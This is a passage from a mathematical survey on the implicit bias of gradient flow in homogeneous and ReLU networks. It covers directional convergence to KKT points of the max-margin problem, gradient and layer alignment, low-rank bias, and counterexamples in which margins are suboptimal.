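With a fixed learning rate, training therefore does not reach much of the late phase in practice. Lyu and Li trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST, without biases beyond the first layer. At a learning rate of 0.01, the normalized margin (here the margin divided by the product of the layer norms) was only about $1.8\times10^{-4}$ after 10,000 epochs, or passes through the data. When they instead raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the loss reached about $10^{-881}$ and the margin reached $1.2\times10^{-3}$. Between epochs 38 and 10,000 of that run, the margin grew about 21-fold while test accuracy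 fell from 99.3% to 99.1%. The larger margin did make the network harder to fool with small changes to the images.

### Why limiting directions are KKT points

The smoothed margin can only rise, and it cannot exceed the largest margin on the unit sphere. Only a finite amount of increase is left at any time, which limits how much the direction can still turn. Let $\beta$ be the angle between the weights and their velocity, so that $\tan\beta$ is the sideways speed divided by the radial speed. If we measure time by $\log\|\theta\|$, the bound on the growth of $\tilde\gamma$ becomes

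$$\frac{d\log\tilde\gamma}{d\log\|\theta\|}\ge L\tan^2\beta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\int\tan^2\beta\;d\log\|\theta\|\le\frac1L\log\frac{\tilde\gamma_\infty}{\tilde\gamma_0},$$

where $\tilde\gamma_\infty$ is the limit of the smoothed margin. The norm goes to infinity, so the integral runs over an infinite range and is still finite. The angle must therefore come arbitrarily close to zero again and again.

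When the angle $\beta$ between the weights and their velocity is small, the weights are nearly a KKT point of the max-margin problem. The velocity is $\sum_ie^{-q_i}y_ig_i$ with $g_i\in\partial_\theta f(x_i;\theta)$, a nonnegative combination of label-signed gradients. The first KKT condition requires the weights to be such a combination, and they nearly are if they point in almost the same direction as the velocity. The second condition allows nonzero coefficients only for examples with the smallest margin $q_i$, which the exponential loss approximately enforces. If the smallest margin is 100 and another example has $q_i=110$, the second example's coefficient is smaller by a factor of $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$. Lyu and Li bound the error in the first condition by a constant times $\sqrt{1-\cos\beta}$ and the error in the second by a constant times $1/\log(1/\mathcal L)$.

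The flow comes close to any limiting direction at arbitrarily late times, and after each such time $\beta$ becomes small before $\log\|\theta\|$ has grown much. The direction moves at bounded speed with respect to $\log\|\theta\|$, so it is still close to the limiting direction when $\beta$ is small. Rescaled to margin 1, the weights at these moments form a sequence of approximate KKT points that converges to the limiting direction. A general theorem on approximate KKT points then implies that the limit is an exact KKT point. The theorem requires a regularity condition on the constraints, which follows from Euler's identity because moving outward along $\theta$ raises $q_i$ at rate $L$ for every example with $q_i=1$. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same argument for mirror flow, bounding the KKT error by an angle and the angle by the growth of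 the weights.

The argument also gives a weak finite-time guarantee. Suppose $L=3$ and the smoothed margin can at most double from its current value. The integral of $\tan^2\beta$ is then at most $\frac13\ln2\approx0.23$. To guarantee a moment with an angle below 5 degrees, the norm has to grow by a factor of about $e^{30}\approx10^{13}$, which would take impractically long because the norm grows only like $(\log t)^{1/3}$. Real networks may align much sooner. Gradient alignment concerns whether the angle stays small, and whether the KKT point has the largest possible margin is a separate problem.

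### A direction that circles for ever

Lyu and Li's theorem applies to every limiting direction, but it does not exclude a flow with more than one. They show that this can happen with a function based on the "Mexican hat", a known example of a flow that never settles. In polar coordinates $(r,\varphi)$ the hat is

$$H=e^{-1/(1-r^2)}\left[1-C(r)\sin\!\left(\varphi-\frac1{1-r^2}\right)\right]\ \text{ for } r<1,\qquad C(r)=\frac{4r^4}{4r^4+(1-r^2)^4},$$

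and $H=0$ for $r\ge1$. It is infinitely differentiable. A groove spirals outward from the top of the hat to the brim at $r=1$.

To turn this into a classifier, take three weights $\theta=(x,y,z)$ and give every training example the same value

$$q(\theta)=\|\theta\|^L\,\bigl(1-H\bigr),$$

where $H$ is evaluated at the point $(x,y)/\|\theta\|$. This is homogeneous of order $L$, and its normalized margin is $1-H$. If the flow starts on the curve $\varphi=1/(1-r^2)$, it stays on that curve, and $r$ tends to 1. The polar angle then goes to infinity. The direction has gone around 0.8 times at $r=0.9$, 8 times at $r=0.99$ and 80 times at $r=0.999$. Its limit points form the whole circle $r=1$. The normalized margin has its maximum value 1 everywhere on that circle, so each limit point is a KKT point, as the theorem requires.

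Definability prevents circling. Smoothness is not enough, because the hat is smoother than any ReLU network and its gradient flow still circles. In an o-minimal structure, a definable subset of the line consists of finitely many intervals and points. Along the ray $\varphi=0$, the sine term changes sign infinitely often before $r$ reaches 1, so the set of radii where $H>e^{-1/(1-r^2)}$ consists of infinitely many separate intervals. The hat is therefore not definable in any o-minimal structure containing the exponential function. On any fixed dataset, the outputs of a ReLU network are piecewise polynomial in the weights, with finitely many pieces, so they cannot oscillate in this way.

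### A path of finite length

Ji and Telgarsky prove that the curve traced by $\theta/\|\theta\|$ on the unit sphere has finite length. A curve of finite length has an endpoint, so the direction converges. By Lyu and Li's theorem, the weights therefore approach the direction of a single KKT point. The normalized output $q_i/\|\theta\|^L$ for each training example also converges.

The margin argument alone does not quite prove this. With $s=\log\|\theta\|$ as the time variable, it shows that the squared speed of the direction has a finite integral, but the length of the path is the integral of the speed itself. A direction moving at speed $1/s$ would have a finite integral of squared speed, since $\int_1^\infty s^{-2}\,ds=1$, and still travel infinitely far.

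We still need a way to bound the distance left to travel in terms of the margin left to gain. This is easy near a quadratic minimum. For $f(x)=x^2$, a point at height $z$ is at distance $\sqrt z$ from the minimum. No such bound exists on the Mexican hat, because near the brim the remaining distance is infinite even though the remaining decrease is tiny.

A desingularizing function $\Psi$ does the conversion. It is continuous with $\Psi(0)=0$ and has a positive, continuous derivative away from zero. The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality, in its simplest form, guarantees that for a definable function $f$ on a bounded region there is such a $\Psi$ with

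$$\Psi'(f(x))\,\|\nabla f(x)\|\ge1\qquad\text{wherever } f(x) \text{ is positive and small enough.}$$

For $f=x^2$, the choice $\Psi(z)=\sqrt z$ gives equality. In general, the inequality means that $\Psi(f)$ has slope at least 1 everywhere near the bottom, so $\Psi(f)$ falls by at least one unit for each unit of length along a path of steepest descent. The total length therefore cannot exceed the starting value of $\Psi(f)$.

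Let $\zeta$ be the length that the direction has travelled so far. Ji and Telgarsky show that, once the weights are large enough and the smoothed margin is close enough to its limit,

$$\frac{d\zeta}{dt}\le-c\,\frac{d}{dt}\Psi\bigl(\tilde\gamma_\infty-\tilde\gamma\bigr)$$

for some constant $c$. The length travelled after a time $t_0$ is then at most $c\,\Psi(\tilde\gamma_\infty-\tilde\gamma(t_0))$, which is finite.

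Two things complicate the proof. The region is unbounded, because the weights go to infinity. And the flow descends the loss rather than climbing the smoothed margin, so the simple steepest-descent argument does not apply. Write $\partial_r$ and $\partial_\perp$ for the radial and sideways parts of a gradient (at a kink, of the shortest subgradient). Dividing the growth rate of the margin by the speed of the direction gives

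$$\frac{d\tilde\gamma}{d\zeta}=\|\theta\|\left(\frac{\|\partial_r\mathcal L\|}{\|\partial_\perp\mathcal L\|}\,\|\partial_r\tilde\gamma\|+\|\partial_\perp\tilde\gamma\|\right).$$

The proof needs a lower bound on this ratio, which it obtains from two inequalities for unbounded regions.

- Suppose first that the gradient of $\tilde\gamma$ is mostly sideways, with $\|\partial_\perp\tilde\gamma\|\ge c_1\|\theta\|^{L/3}\|\partial_r\tilde\gamma\|$. Here the second term in the bracket is enough. The matching inequality is $\Psi'(f)\,\|x\|\,\|\partial f\|\ge1$, applied to $f=\tilde\gamma_\infty-\tilde\gamma$. The factor $\|x\|$ appears because a sideways step of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one.
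- Otherwise only a weaker inequality is available, $\Psi'(f)\,\|x\|^{1+\lambda}\,\|\partial f\|\ge c_2$ for any chosen $\lambda>0$, with a constant $c_2$ that depends on $\lambda$. The extra power of the norm does no damage, because the loss gradient is almost radial in this case. Its radial part exceeds its sideways part by a factor of order $\|\theta\|^{2L/3}$, so the direction hardly moves while the margin grows. With $\lambda=L/3$ the powers of the norm match.

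The weaker inequality has a short proof. The map $x\mapsto x/\|x\|^{1+\lambda}$ sends points far from the origin into a bounded region around it, where the simple form applies. The extra power of $\|x\|$ appears because the map stretches distances.

Earlier Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequalities required either real analytic functions, which excludes ReLU, or structures in which every function grows at most polynomially, which excludes the exponential and logistic losses. Ji and Telgarsky proved versions for locally Lipschitz definable functions, using Wilkie's 1996 theorem that polynomials and the exponential function belong to a common o-minimal structure.

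The proof shows that $\Psi$ exists without giving a formula for it, so the theorem gives no rate of convergence. The theorem also does not relate the limit direction to the direction the weights had when they left the origin. The length bound applies only once the smoothed margin is near its limit, and the direction may change substantially before then.

### Why kinks do not matter here

Kumar and Haupt's early-phase proof does not extend past kinks because a kink can drive two trajectories apart. The late-phase proof needs no bound on how fast nearby trajectories separate, because it tracks the smoothed margin and path length along a single trajectory.

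What it does need is a way to differentiate the loss and the margin along the flow. For a locally Lipschitz definable function $f$ and an absolutely continuous path $z(t)$, the chain rule

$$\frac{d}{dt}f(z(t))=\Bigl\langle h,\frac{dz}{dt}\Bigr\rangle\qquad\text{for every } h\in\partial f(z(t))$$

holds at almost every time $t$. It may seem odd that every subgradient gives the same answer, but the function $|u|$ shows why. A path that crosses $u=0$ at positive speed is at the kink for a single instant, which does not count. A path that stays at $u=0$ has velocity zero there, so any $h$ in $[-1,1]$ gives the product zero. For general locally Lipschitz functions the rule can fail, which is why Lyu and Li list it as an assumption.

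For gradient flow on a ReLU network, the rule implies that at almost every time the velocity is minus the shortest element of the Clarke subdifferential and the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed. The calculations above need no calculus beyond these two facts and Euler's identity, so they hold unchanged when the gradient jumps.

The late-phase theorem also holds when the flow has several solutions from the same starting point, because it applies to each solution separately. If the flow branches at a kink, each branch has a limiting direction, and the directions may differ.

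### What happens to the margins on real images

A network can classify every training point correctly long before the direction of its weights settles. Ji and Telgarsky trained a two-layer squared-ReLU network with 10,000 hidden neurons on points in the plane and plotted its predictions when it first reached perfect training accuracy. After much longer training, the predictions had visibly changed.

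For a larger test they used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They trained three networks. H-AlexNet is a simplified AlexNet without biases, built from convolutional, linear, ReLU and max-pooling layers. It is homogeneous of order 5, so its architecture satisfies the theorem's premises. The other two were standard versions of DenseNet and ResNet, which have biases and skip connections that the theorem does not allow. They trained all three with stochastic gradient descent in batches of 512, without momentum or weight decay, until the loss was $10^{-8}$ or lower.

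They tracked the margin of every training image, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, in H-AlexNet, DenseNet and ResNet. They divided all the margins by the network's median nonnegative margin, because non-homogeneous networks have no natural power of the norm to divide by. They plotted the results against $\ln(n/\mathcal L)$ instead of the number of steps, since any quantity appears to converge if the step size shrinks fast enough. The normalized margins levelled off in all three networks.

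The theorem assumes gradient flow and two classes, so it does not fully cover even the H-AlexNet experiment. Training with full gradients on a subset of the data made the curves smoother but otherwise changed little. The evidence for directional convergence is also indirect, because the plots track margins. Directional convergence implies that the margins converge, but the converse fails, because weight can move between two ReLU neurons with the same direction without changing any output. The plots are therefore consistent with directional convergence but do not demonstrate it, and Ji and Telgarsky do not mention this limitation.

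They called the behaviour of DenseNet a "tantalizing open problem". *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) has since proved directional convergence to a KKT point for networks with residual connections, under a near-homogeneity condition and a stronger separability condition.

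## Alignment of gradients and layers late in training

Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that the angle between $\theta$ and $-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)$ tends to zero if the five premises for directional convergence hold and each output also has a locally Lipschitz gradient with respect to the weights. The gradient then converges in direction too, which directional convergence of the weights alone does not guarantee. The result covers deep linear and squared-ReLU networks but not ReLU networks.

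If the outputs are twice continuously differentiable, the theorem no longer needs definability. It then covers even Lyu and Li's spiralling function, where the weights circle forever but the angle between the weights and the gradient still goes to zero.

### Why a KKT point is not enough

Lyu and Li showed that every limiting direction is the direction of a KKT point, and that the angle becomes arbitrarily small at some late times. These results don't rule out the angle growing again between those times.

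The weights can be close to the max-margin direction while the gradient still points in a noticeably different direction. For example (this example is not from the paper), take a network with output $a^2x_1+b^2x_2$, trained with the exponential loss on $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with label 1. The max-margin direction is $a=b$. Suppose training has reached $a^2=100$ and $b^2=99$. The weights are then only 0.14 degrees from the max-margin direction, but the second example has $e\approx2.7$ times the influence on the gradient because its output is smaller by 1. The negative gradient is therefore about 25 degrees away from the weights.

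The KKT conditions require only that some nonnegative combination of the two examples' gradients be parallel to the weights, and equal coefficients achieve that here. The loss gradient instead uses the coefficients $e^{-q_i}$, whose ratio depends on the difference between the two outputs. That difference has almost no effect on the normalized margin when the outputs are this large. In this example, gradient flow soon closes the gap between the outputs, and the angle between the weights and the negative loss gradient falls below 5 degrees by the time the weight norm has grown by 1%.

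### The potential function

To prove that the angle stays small, Ji and Telgarsky work with the numerator of the smoothed margin, $\alpha(\theta)=\ell^{-1}(\mathcal L(\theta))$. Its gradient has the same direction as $-\nabla\mathcal L$. They define

$$J(\theta)=\frac{\|\nabla\alpha(\theta)\|^2}{\|\theta\|^{2L-2}}.$$

For large weights, $\alpha$ is almost homogeneous of order $L$. An approximate version of Euler's identity then fixes the part of $\nabla\alpha$ that points along the weights, and

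$$J\approx\frac{(L\,\tilde\gamma_\infty)^2}{\cos^2\beta},$$

where $\tilde\gamma_\infty$ is the limit of the smoothed margin and $\beta$ is the angle between the weights and the negative gradient. So $J$ is close to its floor exactly when $\beta$ is small. A value 1% above the floor corresponds to an angle of 5.7 degrees.

If $\beta$ is tiny at some late time, it can grow again only if $J$ rises. Ji and Telgarsky show that $J$ rises at a rate of at most a constant times $\omega(t)\sin^2\beta$, for some positive function $\omega$, and that the integral of $\omega\tan^2\beta$ over all time is finite because the smoothed margin is bounded. Since $\sin^2\beta \le \tan^2\beta$, the total amount $J$ can rise after time $t$ shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

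The bound on the growth of $J$ uses second derivatives of the outputs, so it needs the Lipschitz assumption. The smoothed minimum in $\alpha$ also has large second derivatives when several examples are nearly tied, but it is concave, so they can only lower $J$. ReLU has convex kinks. When the weights cross one, the gradient becomes longer and $J$ jumps up. (This is an inference from the chain rule.) A proof for ReLU would have to bound the sum of these jumps.

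### Gradients at a kink

The limiting direction itself can lie on a kink, as in a two-neuron network constructed here for illustration:

$$f(x)=a\,\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)-b\,\sigma(\langle u,x\rangle).$$

The positive example is $(1,0)$ and the negative one is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Initially, $w$ points along $(1,-1)$, $u$ points along $(0,1)$, and $a=b=\|w\|=\|u\|$. Each neuron is at its kink on the other class's example. If a neuron moves to either side of the kink, the flow pushes it back, so the weights move outward along a fixed ray, with their velocity always parallel to them.

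The velocity is a weighted average of the gradients on the two sides of the kinks, neither of which is parallel to the weights. The negative gradient is 35 degrees from the weights if both neurons are slightly off on the opposing example, and 16 degrees if both are slightly on. Gradient descent with finite steps would keep landing on one side or the other, so the gradients it computes would never align with the weights.

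If the activation pattern on the training set eventually stops changing, this difficulty disappears. From then on the flow matches that of a network whose ReLUs are replaced by fixed on-off switches. That network's output is a polynomial in the weights, so the smooth theorem applies and the gradient aligns at any depth. This is an inference, but *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* uses a closely related condition in its analysis of other optimizers. It replaces smoothness with the convergence of normalized subgradients, which holds if the signs of the ReLU inputs stabilize. Two-layer ReLU runs on MNIST appear to violate this condition.

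### Deep linear networks

For a linear network with one output, gradient alignment leads to layer alignment in a few lines. Let $g=\sum_i|\ell'(q_i)|\,y_ix_i$. The negative gradient for layer $k$ is

$$-\nabla_{W_k}\mathcal L=(W_L\cdots W_{k+1})^\top\,(W_{k-1}\cdots W_1\,g)^\top.$$

This is a column times a row, so it has rank one whatever the weights are.

1. The inner product of $W_k$ with its negative gradient is $\langle W_L\cdots W_1,g\rangle$, the same for every layer. Together with gradient alignment, this means that each layer ends up with a share $1/L$ of the squared weight norm. Every layer therefore grows without limit and aligns with its own gradient.
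2. The last matrix $W_L$ is a row, and its direction converges to some unit row $v_{L-1}^\top$.
3. The column factor in the gradient of $W_{L-1}$ is $W_L^\top$, which points along $v_{L-1}$. Since $W_{L-1}$ aligns with this gradient, $W_{L-1}/\|W_{L-1}\|$ tends to $v_{L-1}v_{L-2}^\top$ for some unit vector $v_{L-2}$.
4. Repeating the step down to the first layer gives $W_k/\|W_k\|\to v_kv_{k-1}^\top$ for every $k$, with $v_L=1$. Adjacent layers share a vector, so multiplying them loses no norm.
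5. In the first layer, the row factor of the gradient is $g^\top$. The product $W_L\cdots W_1$ therefore points along $g$ in the limit. Since $g$ is a nonnegative combination of the vectors $y_ix_i$ in which the examples with the smallest margin dominate, the product satisfies the optimality conditions of the linear max-margin problem. That problem is convex, so the product tends to the linear classifier with the largest margin.

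Ji and Telgarsky had proved most of this in 2018 by a different route, based on balancedness. They bound the part of each layer outside its largest singular value by a constant $D$ that depends only on the starting weights:

$$\|W_k\|_F^2-\|W_k\|_2^2\le D.$$

With small initial weights, this remainder becomes negligible long before the norms are large. If a three-layer network starts with a norm of 0.01 in each layer, $D$ is at most 0.0003, so by the time a layer reaches norm 1, at most 0.03% of its squared norm comes from singular values other than the largest.

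The 2018 theorem also applies earlier in training. It needs only a nonzero gradient and an average loss no higher than that of the zero predictor, which is far above the 2020 theorem's threshold. It covers gradient descent with suitably decreasing steps. However, its max-margin result holds only for almost all datasets, and only if the support vectors (the examples closest to the best separating hyperplane) span the whole input space. The 2020 theorem needs neither condition. Although neither paper states this, the two theorems can be chained, since the 2018 theorem brings the loss to zero and the 2020 theorem applies once the loss is low enough.

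Singular vectors match as a result of growth, and the match is not itself conserved. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* proves that a network that starts with matching singular vectors can lose the match under gradient flow.

The same structure follows more directly with weight decay, which adds a penalty $\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss $\mathcal L$. If the penalized loss is smooth enough for gradient descent to bring its gradient to zero, the weights satisfy $\lambda\theta=-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)$ in the limit, so they are parallel to the negative loss gradient and have finite norm. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) uses this identity to show that every layer of a deep linear network ends up with rank one.

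### Neurons that switch on together

With ReLUs between the layers, the full matrix law of balancedness fails, so the 2018 proof fails too. Le and Jegelka (2022) show in *Training invariances and the low-rank phenomenon* that part of the law still holds. They assume gradient flow, a differentiable loss, and weights whose signs no longer change. The network then splits into the products of the weights along each path from input to output, and into a fixed tree-shaped ReLU network whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$.

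Le and Jegelka prove that if two neurons $j$ and $k$ in the same hidden layer are active on the same training examples, the inner product of their incoming weights minus the inner product of their outgoing weights stays constant. The submatrix of $W_hW_h^\top-W_{h+1}^\top W_{h+1}$ for neurons active on every example is therefore conserved, as in a linear network.

Le and Jegelka also show why the law does not extend to all neurons. Consider two neurons $j$ and $k$ in the same layer and a single example. Let $z_j$ and $z_k$ be their inputs, and let $s_j$ and $s_k$ measure how much the loss would fall if their outputs rose slightly. If both neurons are on, the inner product of their incoming weight vectors and that of their outgoing weight vectors both change at the rate $s_jz_k+s_kz_j$. If only $j$ is on, the incoming inner product changes at the rate $s_jz_k$ and the outgoing one at the rate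 $s_kz_j$. These rates can be very different. For example, they are $-10$ and $0.1$ when $z_j=1$, $z_k=-10$, $s_j=1$ and $s_k=0.1$. Le and Jegelka suggest that a symmetric initialization might prevent such imbalances, but leave this open.

Their main consequence is for networks that end in several linear layers after an arbitrary ReLU network. The law holds in full for these layers because linear neurons are always active. If the norms of these layers go to infinity, each layer tends to rank one and adjacent layers align. A corollary combines this with directional convergence for fully connected ReLU networks under the logistic loss, assuming no entry of the limiting direction is zero.

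The corollary requires the average loss to start below $\ell(0)$, but the theorem it uses for the growth of the weights requires the total loss to be below that value. The corollary's condition on zero entries also excludes any network with a dead neuron, whose weights stay fixed while the rest grow. This condition seems unnecessary for fully connected final layers, since the gradient with respect to a final linear layer has no kinks and the conservation law follows directly from the chain rule.

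### A deep ReLU network whose layers never align

Layer alignment can fail completely when there is a ReLU after the first layer. The three-layer network with the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$, whose first matrix keeps rank two near the origin, shows this in the late phase too. In that example the rows of the first matrix have lengths $p$ and $q$, the second-layer weights are $(p,q)$ and the output weight is $a=\sqrt{p^2+q^2}$. The outputs on the two examples are $ap^2$ and $aq^2$, and under the exponential loss

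$$\frac{dp}{dt}=a\,p\,e^{-ap^2},\qquad\frac{dq}{dt}=a\,q\,e^{-aq^2}.$$

Both $p$ and $q$ go to infinity, with $p/q\to1$. In the limit, the two rows are equally long and still 127 degrees apart, so the first matrix's top left singular vector is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The next matrix's top right singular vector is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Layer alignment requires these two vectors to become parallel, but they are perpendicular.

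The starting weights that produce the rank-two pattern near the origin have positive probability, and they all lead to the same limiting direction. The argument still holds when hidden layers of one neuron with positive weights are added, so layer alignment can fail at every depth of three or more. A theorem proving layer alignment for deep ReLU networks would therefore need to restrict the data or the starting weights.

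No activation changes in this example, so the gradient does align with the weights. The next step depends on linearity, because in a linear network the gradient of each layer is a single column times a row. In a ReLU network, each training example has its own active paths and adds its own column times a row. The KKT conditions then imply that, in the limiting direction, no layer has rank higher than the number of training examples with the smallest margin. This bound is an inference, and it holds for ReLU networks of any depth, including at kinks. In this example, two training examples tie for the smallest margin and the first layer has rank two. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) proves for discrete steps that limits of suitably scaled subgradients combine contributions only from examples with the smallest margin.

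High rank also allows a larger margin here. The limiting network has a normalized margin of 0.096, whereas no three-layer network with a rank-one first matrix exceeds 0.086 on these data.

Alignment can also hold class by class. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) studies two-layer networks trained on several classes, where inputs from the same class point in similar directions and inputs from different classes do not. The weights split into one block per class. Within each block, both layers approach rank one with matching vectors, but the full matrices do not approach rank one.

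### Low rank under gradient flow and in minimum-norm networks

Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, prove that gradient flow does not always minimize rank. They train a two-layer ReLU network with two hidden neurons and two outputs on two points, using the square loss. The inputs are unit vectors strictly between 90 and 180 degrees apart, and the targets are linearly independent unit vectors. A network whose first weight matrix has rank one can fit these data exactly, using two neurons that point in opposite directions. But if gradient flow starting from small weights reaches zero loss, the first weight matrix always has rank two.

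As in the one-example case, a neuron that starts small and responds to only one input ends up pointing in nearly the same direction as that input. The two neurons end up pointing close to the two inputs, so they cannot be exactly opposite.

A further theorem shows that the first matrix need not even be close to rank one. If the output weights start at zero and the inputs are 120 degrees apart, then with probability at least 22%, gradient flow reaches zero loss and the first matrix's two rows end up between 60 and 150 degrees apart, with comparable lengths. In the paper's experiment with inputs just over 90 degrees apart, 79 of 288 runs reached negligible loss, and the first matrix was not close to rank one in any of them.

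The positive results are about networks with the smallest possible weight norm, which gradient flow may or may not find. Suppose a network of depth $k$ with layer norms at most $B$ fits a regression dataset. Suppose also that the labels are nonnegative and that some input of norm at most 1 has a label of at least 1. Then in the minimum-norm network of greater depth $k'$ that fits the data, the ratio of the largest singular value to the Frobenius norm, averaged over the layers, is at least $B^{-k/k'}$. For $B=2$, $k=3$ and $k'=30$ this bound is 0.93, and an average of 1 would mean that every layer has rank one. The proof spreads the shallow network's norm over many layers, much as Bantzis and colleagues do for escape directions.

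For classification, the corresponding bound applies to the global optimum of the max-margin problem and approaches only $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ as the depth grows. The added layers need two neurons to carry both positive and negative outputs, because a single ReLU cannot output a negative number. Both bounds apply to an average over the layers, so a few layers can still have high rank.

Experiments on larger networks show partial alignment at most. In 2018, Ji and Telgarsky trained a standard AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and measured the ratio of spectral norm to Frobenius norm in its last three layers. The ratio rose well above its minimum for matrices of those sizes (0.03, 0.016 and 0.32), but the layers did not reach rank one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compares the singular vectors of neighbouring layers. The vectors with the largest singular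 values match weakly soon after training begins, and then the match fades. In the Transformer, a visible pattern comes from the query and key matrices, which have no nonlinearity between them.

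## Stationary points of the margin problem and true margin maximization

Once its loss is low enough, a deep ReLU network converges in direction to a KKT point of the max-margin problem, but that point need not maximize the margin. A global optimum has the smallest norm of all weights that satisfy the constraints, and a local optimum has the smallest norm among nearby weights that satisfy them. Vardi and colleagues ask which architectures guarantee that the KKT point is a global or local optimum.

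### Margins of weights and margins of functions

The max-margin problem measures the size of a network by the norm of its weights, but one can also measure the size of the function it computes. For a function $g$, let $R(g)$ be the smallest value of $\frac12\|\theta\|^2$ over all weights $\theta$ with which the network computes $g$. If $\theta$ is a global optimum of the max-margin problem, then the function it computes minimizes $R(g)$ subject to $y_ig(x_i)\ge1$. The converse fails because weights that compute a minimizer of $R$ need not have the smallest norm. For example, the network $uvx$ computes the same function for $(u,v)=(2,\frac12)$ and $(1,1)$, but half the squared norm is 2.125 for the first and 1 for the second.

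$R$ depends on the architecture. For fully connected linear networks that compute $\langle\beta,x\rangle$, minimizing the norm of the weights minimizes the Euclidean norm $\|\beta\|$ at any depth, according to a 2018 result by Gunasekar and colleagues that Vardi and colleagues cite. By the same result, for diagonal linear networks with $L$ layers it minimizes $\sum_i|\beta_i|^{2/L}$, which favours sparse $\beta$. In a two-layer ReLU network, $\frac12(a^2+\|w\|^2)\ge|a|\|w\|$ with equality when $|a|=\|w\|$, so $R(g)$ is the smallest possible $\sum_j|a_j|\|w_j\|$ among networks that compute $g$.

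Fully connected linear networks of any depth reach a global optimum in both senses, as Vardi and colleagues prove. If $\beta$ is the product of the layers, then $\|\beta\|\le\prod_k\|W_k\|_F$, and the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

$$\sum_k\|W_k\|_F^2\ \ge\ L\,\|\beta\|^{2/L}.$$

The limit of gradient flow attains equality, because its layers have rank one, equal norms and matching singular vectors. Its $\beta$ is also the shortest vector that satisfies the constraints, so no feasible weights have a smaller norm.

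### A neuron that never moves

ReLU networks have no such guarantee, even with two layers. Vardi and colleagues train a network with two hidden neurons on $x_1=(1,\frac14)$ and $x_2=(-1,\frac14)$, both with label 1. Suppose the first neuron is initially active on both examples and has a positive output weight, while the second is active on neither and is therefore dead.

If $w_1$ leans towards $x_1$, the output on $x_2$ is smaller and $x_2$ has more influence on the gradient, which reduces the lean. The horizontal part of $w_1$ therefore stays bounded while the vertical part grows without limit. The direction of the weights tends to that of the KKT point

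$$w_1=(0,2),\quad a_1=2,\quad w_2=(0,0),\quad a_2=0,$$

whose squared norm is 8. For small $\varepsilon>0$, the nearby weights

$$w_1=(\tfrac\varepsilon2,\,2-2\varepsilon),\quad a_1=2,\quad w_2=(-\sqrt{2\varepsilon},\,0),\quad a_2=\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

also give output 1 on both examples. Their squared norm is $8-4\varepsilon+\frac{17}4\varepsilon^2$, so the KKT point is not even a local optimum. The first neuron can be shorter if it leans towards $x_1$, and the second cheaply makes up the shortfall on $x_2$.

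The best solution gives each example its own neuron and has a total squared norm of $16/\sqrt{17}\approx3.88$. Its normalized margin is 0.258, compared with 0.125 for the network that gradient flow finds. The gap can be arbitrarily large. With inputs $(\pm1,0.01)$, the squared norm is 200 for the gradient flow network and about 4 for the best solution.

The theorem holds for any initial scale and under small changes to the inputs. If the two neurons start with random directions and signs, a count of angles puts the probability of a failing start at about 0.6%. With 20 neurons, the chance that one positive neuron initially responds only to $x_1$ and another only to $x_2$ is about 98%, so wider networks probably avoid this failure. Networks can also reach a suboptimal margin without dead neurons. This happens to a leaky ReLU network, whose neurons cannot die, on the dataset with three added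 points from Lyu and colleagues (2021).

### Neurons at their kinks

Vardi and colleagues note that gradient descent often ends without zero-weight neurons, and ask whether the KKT point is then optimal. In two-layer linear networks without shared weights, a KKT point is a global optimum if every hidden neuron has nonzero weights.

In ReLU networks, a KKT point of the margin problem need not be even a local optimum. Take the four examples $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm1)$, all with label 1, and four neurons that each point at one example with output weight 1. This is a KKT point with squared norm 8, and each neuron's input is zero, where the ReLU has its kink, on the two neighbouring examples. Now move all four neurons clockwise, so that the one at $(0,1)$ goes to $(\varepsilon,1-\varepsilon)$ for small $\varepsilon>0$. Each neuron begins to respond to the next example around the circle, so every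 output is still $(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon=1$, but the squared norm falls to $8-8\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$.

Gradient flow reaches this KKT point if each neuron starts exactly along its example. These kinks push weights away on both sides, so a neuron that starts slightly off would turn further away (an inference from the gradient). But gradient flow can also converge to a point on the kinks in less artificial cases. *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks* (2023) studies a two-layer network whose positive neurons end up perpendicular to the negative input, and proves that this limit is also not a local optimum.

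Away from the kinks, two-layer networks do better. Vardi and colleagues prove that if every hidden neuron has a nonzero input on every training example at the KKT point, the point is a local optimum. Small changes to the weights then leave all activation patterns alone. With $u_j=a_jw_j$, the local problem becomes

$$\min\ \sum_j\|u_j\|\quad\text{subject to constraints that are linear in the } u_j,$$

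which is convex, so the KKT conditions are sufficient. The proof does not extend to networks with shared weights, and Vardi and colleagues give a convolutional counterexample.

The KKT point can still be far from the global optimum. Suppose we add $x_3=(0,-1)$ with label 1 to the data $(\pm1,\frac14)$, and start with one neuron pointing straight up and the other straight down. Gradient flow keeps both directions and reaches a KKT point with squared norm 10. Pointing one neuron at $x_1$ and using the other to cover $x_2$ and $x_3$ gives a squared norm of about 5.1.

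### Three or more layers

With more layers, nonzero inputs no longer guarantee a local optimum. The counterexample from Vardi and colleagues is a diagonal network, linear or ReLU, with $L\ge3$ layers and the single example $(1,1)$ with label 1. If all weights start at 1, symmetry keeps the two coordinates equal, and at the limit each contributes half of the output. A coordinate that contributes $p$ needs a squared norm of $L\,p^{2/L}$. For $L\ge3$ this is concave in $p$, so any uneven split has a smaller total squared norm. With three layers, the total is 3.78 for the even split and 3 when one coordinate produces the whole output. With two layers, the squared norm is linear in $p$, so all splits have the same total.

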